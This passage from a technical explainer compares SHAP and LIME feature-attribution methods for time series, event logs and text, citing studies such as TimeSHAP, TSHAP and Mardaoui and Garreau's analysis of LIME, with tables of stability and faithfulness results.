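where "without w" means that background values fill the window, and "only w" means that they fill everything else. Each step then gets the average of its windows' values, divided by the window length. A series of 200 steps, with a 20-step window that moves five steps at a time, has 37 windows. It takes 75 model evaluations per background series, plus one for the instance.

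Le Nguyen and Ifrim call these values exact. They are exact Shapley values for each division into two parts, but not for the whole set of windows. Suppose a model returns 1 if all ten segments of a series are intact and 0 otherwise. The formula gives each segment 0.5, so the values add up to 5 instead of 1. Ordinary SHAP gives each segment 0.1.

The units can also be whole channels. *ShaTS* (2025) groups the readings of each sensor or actuator in an industrial plant, so it calculates 44 values regardless of the length of the time window. With 2,000 coalitions and 40 background rows, its running time stayed nearly constant as the window grew. SHAP, which calculated a value for every reading and then added the values up by sensor, soon exceeded the one-second limit for real-time use. But ShaTS shows only which sensor mattered, not when.

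For Alice's 1,000 features, the main choices compare as follows:

| Unit | Amount of computation | Detail lost |
|---|---|---|
| One channel on one day | 2^1000 coalitions | None |
| Ten segments in each channel | 2^100 coalitions | The day |
| Ten segments across all channels | 1,024 coalitions | The day and the channel |
| One unit per channel | 1,024 coalitions | All timing |
| A ten-day window against the rest, moved five days at a time | 39 evaluations per background series, plus one | The day, the channel and local accuracy |

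Some methods explain a series using units other than stretches of time. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) also applies SHAP to frequencies and summary statistics. *ShapeX* (2025) calculates Shapley values for the parts of a series that match characteristic shapes learned in training. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) explains forecasts using features that the user defines in advance. It trains a second model to predict the forecast from those features and runs TreeSHAP on that model, so the attributions are exact only for the second model.

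### Old events as one unit

An account history may contain thousands of events, of which only the last few matter. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) studied a neural network that detects when a fraudster has taken over a bank account in *TimeSHAP*. The network reads logins, transactions and changes of settings in order and keeps a summary of earlier events. If KernelSHAP changes only the latest event, that event gets all the credit. TimeSHAP changes earlier events too. In the sequences that the network flagged as fraud, the latest event accounted for only 41 percent of the score on average.

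To limit the computation, TimeSHAP divides the history into an older and a newer part and calculates their two Shapley values from four coalitions. It moves the dividing line back one event at a time until the older part's value falls below a tolerance, then treats that part as one unit. Bento and colleagues tried this on 1,000 flagged sequences, with up to 32,000 coalitions per explanation:

| | No grouping | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.025 | Tolerance 0.05 |
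|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of units | 138.5 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Largest number of units | 2,187 | 1,132 | 1,130 | 879 |
| Sequences short enough for exact values | 10% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Standard deviation over ten runs, relative to the mean | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Grouping made the attributions more repeatable, but their relative variation was still large. Some of the improvement may come from removing the tiny attributions of old events, since relative variation becomes very large when the mean is close to zero.

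TimeSHAP measures the value of the older part of a sequence before grouping it, so Nayebi and colleagues are only partly right to object that it assumes the earliest steps matter least. If one old event matters a great deal, TimeSHAP normally keeps that event and all later ones out of the group. Grouping then saves little computation, which may be why one sequence still had 1,130 units at a tolerance of 0.025. The main risk is that two old events with opposite effects cancel out and are grouped, so the explanation shows neither.

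One flagged account had 286 events, and TimeSHAP grouped the oldest 277. The transaction under review contributed only 0.001 to the score of 0.84. A change to the account's settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the transaction just before the current one contributed 0.24. Fraud analysts recognize the sequence of a settings change, a login and a transaction as typical of stolen accounts, and an explanation limited to the latest event would have missed it.

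That match with the analysts' knowledge makes the explanation plausible, but plausibility is weaker evidence than a test on the model. TimeSHAP also gave the client's age a high attribution across the flagged sequences, which led to a separate audit that found the model's false-positive rate differed for older clients.

TimeSHAP can also explain single cells, meaning one feature of one event. It first finds the most important events and features, then treats only the cells where they intersect as separate units. In an example with 60 events and ten features, two events and three features pass the importance threshold. The 600 cells then form 13 groups, which have 8,192 coalitions. TimeSHAP could miss a cell that matters only in combination with others if neither its event nor its feature stands out.

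*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extended TimeSHAP to intensive-care records, where the model makes a prediction at every step. The extension explains each prediction from all the steps up to that point. This shows how the reasons for the predictions change during a patient's stay, but requires a new explanation for every step.

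### What to put in a gap

When a segment is treated as absent, the explainer has to replace its values. The usual replacements are zeros, an average, random noise, a straight line between the ends of the gap or a segment from a real series. This choice is separate from whether the explainer uses LIME or SHAP.

Zeros need the least computation, but they are often not neutral. Le Nguyen and Ifrim trained the ROCKET classifier on 49 two-class data sets and gave it an all-zero series. On 42 of the data sets, ROCKET assigned one of the classes a probability above 0.95.

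Le Nguyen and Ifrim also measured how much the background affects the attributions. They made series of 200 steps with two bursts of sine waves, and wrote a rule that counts the cycles and returns "positive" if the two frequencies add up to more than 60. Because they knew the rule, they could define the correct attribution as each burst's frequency minus 30 inside the burst and zero elsewhere. They compared TSHAP's attributions with it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

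| Background | Similarity to the correct attribution | Time for 30 explanations (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| Average training series | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| All 30 training series | 0.91 | 5.95 |
| One series at the cut-off of 60 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

Zeros look useless as a background here only because the correct attribution measures each burst's frequency from 30, half the cut-off. In another version of the test, the rule returned the sum of the frequencies, the correct attribution measured each burst from zero, and TSHAP scored 0.92 with a background of zeros. A background of zeros is therefore good for explaining how a signal differs from silence but poor for explaining why it is above the cut-off. A single well-chosen series can also work as well as 30 series and take about a hundredth of the time, though finding a series at the cut-off is harder for a black-box model than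 for a rule one has written.

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, used only SHAP to isolate the effects of segmentation and background. They combined eight ways to segment a series with two backgrounds, zeros and the average training series, and tested them with four classifiers on five data sets. The data included hand gestures, eye movements and the brightness of stars.

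For most pairs of data set and classifier, neither choice made much difference. Segments of equal length did as well as or better than nearly all the more elaborate methods, some of which take a lot of computation. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than where the boundaries fall. In preliminary tests, using several random training series as the background improved results marginally but took much more computation.

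They also found that dividing each segment's Shapley value equally among its time steps improved the scores in the vast majority of cases, though it made practically no difference when the segments were of equal length. Suppose a segment of 50 steps has a value of 0.50 and a segment of five steps has 0.40. If every step inherits its segment's full value, the 50 steps all rank first. If the values are divided, each step in the long segment gets 0.01 and each step in the short one gets 0.08, so the five steps rank first.

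Which background looks better can depend on the test. Papadeas and colleagues explained a MiniRocket classifier on the GunPoint data, which record the hand movements of people drawing or pointing a gun. When one test replaced important time steps with the average series of the opposite class, the average background did better. The zero background did better in InterpretTime, a 2023 test by Turbé and colleagues that uses random values instead.

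The second result is weaker evidence. InterpretTime was designed for classifiers trained on partly noisy data, so that they have already seen corrupted series. Papadeas and colleagues left out this training because it made classifiers other than neural networks less accurate. Without it, MiniRocket's accuracy on the series explained with the average background fell slightly and then rose as the test corrupted more of the data. A fall in the score should mean that the test has removed something important, but here it didn't reliably mean that.

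These tests also report averages, which can hide that a method finds the right time steps in most series but fails badly in the rest. Those failures matter to the people whose cases are being explained. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) proposes plotting the drop in the model's score for every series instead of averaging.

### LIME and SHAP on the same series

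Le Nguyen and Ifrim compared the two families. On the synthetic series, they measured similarity to the correct attribution. On five real data sets, they replaced the top tenth of the steps with zeros and measured how far a MiniRocket classifier's output moved in the expected direction. Random attributions scored 0.15 on one of these sets, Wine, better than several of the real methods, so the table also gives the average without Wine.

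| Method | Synthetic: similarity | Synthetic: seconds | Real data: average | Real data without Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMESegment | 0.27 | 488 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| LEFTIST (LIME) | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Stationary WindowSHAP | 0.80 | 534 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.80 | 7.9 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Sliding WindowSHAP | 0.91 | 9.3 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| TSHAP, sliding window | 0.91 | 6.0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
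| Random attributions | 0.00 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

On the synthetic data, every SHAP method in the table beat both LIME methods, and LIMESegment was worse than random attributions at identifying the relevant steps. However, the SHAP methods replaced removed values with values from the training series, while LEFTIST and LIMESegment used their own replacement methods. Since changing the background alone raised TSHAP's score from −0.17 to 0.91, the difference between LEFTIST's 0.62 and WindowSHAP's 0.80 could easily come from how they replace removed values.

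The results differ on the real data, where LIMESegment has the second-highest average of the methods in the table if Wine is included. The closest to a direct comparison of LIME and SHAP is LEFTIST against stationary WindowSHAP, since both use equal segments. Without Wine, they score the same. Changing from fixed to sliding windows within SHAP adds about 0.09, so on these data the choice of units mattered more than the choice between LIME and SHAP.

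Even this conclusion is tentative. Stationary WindowSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values for about ten equal segments, so their results should be nearly the same, as they were on the synthetic data. On Wine, however, one scored 0.21 and the other −0.04. The differences between methods are therefore hardly larger than those between two estimates of almost the same quantity. The test also fills gaps with zeros, and Le Nguyen and Ifrim had themselves shown that zeros are informative to a related classifier.

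Neither family was clearly faster. LEFTIST was by far the fastest method and LIMESegment was nearly the slowest. Both WindowSHAP versions use KernelSHAP, but one took more than 50 times as long as the other because its windows formed more units.

Robustness scores for time series need the same caution as those for tables. *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations* tested LIME and two gradient-based methods on physiological recordings. LIME was among the less sensitive methods, but the paper suggests this may simply be because it assigns smaller scores. Explanations were more sensitive when the model received a shorter stretch of data.

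### Records of events

Companies and hospitals log each case as a sequence of events. A loan application might pass through submission, a credit check, a request for documents and a decision, and a model can predict the outcome from the steps so far. The sequence first has to be turned into columns. Aggregate encoding counts how often each activity has occurred, which discards the order. Index-based encoding keeps the order by giving each position its own columns, so longer sequences need more columns.

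Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, compared LIME and SHAP on logs covering manufacturing, hospital patients with sepsis and loan applications. They trained XGBoost models to predict the outcome of each case and explained each case ten times. The next table shows how closely LIME's ten lists of top features agreed, where 1 means identical lists. "Separate models" means one model for each number of completed events.

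| Encoding | Sepsis | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate, one model | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Aggregate, separate models | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Index-based, separate models | 0.33 | 0.24 |

SHAP scored 1.00 in every case and took less than a second per explanation, whereas LIME took longer as the number of columns grew. Velmurugan and colleagues don't name their SHAP algorithm, but identical results on tables of up to 1,654 columns suggest TreeSHAP, since KernelSHAP would have had to sample the coalitions. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) likewise describes an earlier stability study of LIME and SHAP on event logs as using model-specific SHAP. The perfect score is useful to someone with an XGBoost model, but it isn't evidence that SHAP is more repeatable than LIME on a black-box model.

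The two methods were much closer on faithfulness. Velmurugan and colleagues changed the features that appeared most often in the ten explanations and measured how far the prediction moved. SHAP usually did slightly better, though both methods had low to moderate scores. LIME's feature lists for the sepsis patients were unstable, but its scores were not noticeably worse as a result, probably because combining ten explanations removed much of the noise.

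Earlier work had found that aggregate encoding with a single model gave the most accurate predictions, but Velmurugan and colleagues found that both explainers were generally least faithful with this combination. A lender might therefore have to give up some accuracy to get more faithful explanations.

*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (August 2026) compared LIME and SHAP with AC4PM, a method based on causal analysis, using a neural network as well as XGBoost. With XGBoost, LIME was slightly more stable than AC4PM. But LIME's stability on a log with one classifier was a poor guide to its stability with the other. The correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.88 for AC4PM. SHAP was also more consistent than LIME.

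LIME was less stable on logs with longer sequences. The correlation between sequence length and stability was −0.66 for the neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, so length alone doesn't explain the instability. This fits the tests on tabular data, where repeatability also depended on the kind of model.

Segmentation is harder to apply to event logs than to time series. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* points out that neighbouring events may be strongly linked or, where a process loops or branches, hardly linked at all. A fixed segment could join the end of a credit check to the start of an unrelated request for documents. Removing one event can also produce an impossible history, such as a loan that was paid out but never approved.

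### Removing words

In text, the natural way to make a unit absent is to delete it. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what LIME's coefficients measure when words are deleted. LIME picks a random number of the text's distinct words and deletes every occurrence of each. If "good" appears ten times in a review, LIME deletes all ten together, so the explanation can't show which one mattered.

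By default, the LIME library makes 5,000 such texts and weights each by exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D is the cosine distance from the original text and ν is 0.25. A text that keeps half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth has a weight of 0.02. The formula in the original paper lacks the 2, so its weights fall faster as D increases.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that with enough samples the coefficients settle on fixed values. For a long text and a very wide kernel, they are approximately

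β_j ≈ 3 × [average output when word j is present − the same average for a typical word]

The factor of 3 and the comparison with a typical word both come from the sampling. If a word is still present, LIME has probably removed few words, so each other word is present with a probability of about two thirds instead of a half. For a model that returns 1 if the text contains "food" and 0 otherwise, the formula correctly gives "food" a weight of 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 and every other word a weight of about 0.

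The paper's next example is a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". The coefficients in the table follow from the paper's formulas for a long review that contains all three words. For the SHAP values, deleted words count as absent.

| Method | "food" | "about" | "everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
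| LIME, default kernel | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

LIME and SHAP agree much more closely here than on the sickness score. LIME's text sampling makes every number of remaining words about equally likely, and SHAP's average over orders also gives every coalition size the same total weight. The kernel causes most of the remaining difference for "food". Both methods rank "food" first because it is enough by itself.

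Mardaoui and Garreau also studied linear models that use TF-IDF, which gives high values to words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. A word's true contribution in these models is its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, and LIME's attribution is about 1.36 times that. It is too high because TF-IDF rescales every text's vector to the same length, so deleting some words increases the values of the others. The factor is about the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the attributions no longer add up to the prediction.

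The theorem has the same weakness as the one for tables, because the number of samples it requires contains the factor exp(10/ν²), about 10⁶⁹ at the default kernel width ν. Yet in 100 repeated runs on reviews with about 30 different words, the coefficients estimated from 5,000 samples were close to the predicted ones. The coefficients still depend on the kernel width. In one example, the coefficient for "came" was negative at a width of 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

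The detailed results cover models that count words or check whether they occur, so they don't show how well LIME explains a language model that reads words in order. Deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning, and deleting words at random produces text unlike what people write. Whether an explanation looks faithful can also depend on whether words are deleted or replaced, as it did for one Llama model in the *ICE* tests.

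Whole sentences can serve as units instead. This keeps "not" and "good" together. A letter of ten sentences has 1,024 coalitions, about a fifth of LIME's default number of samples. If Alice had sent such a letter with her application, the lender would learn which sentence counted against her, but not which words in it.
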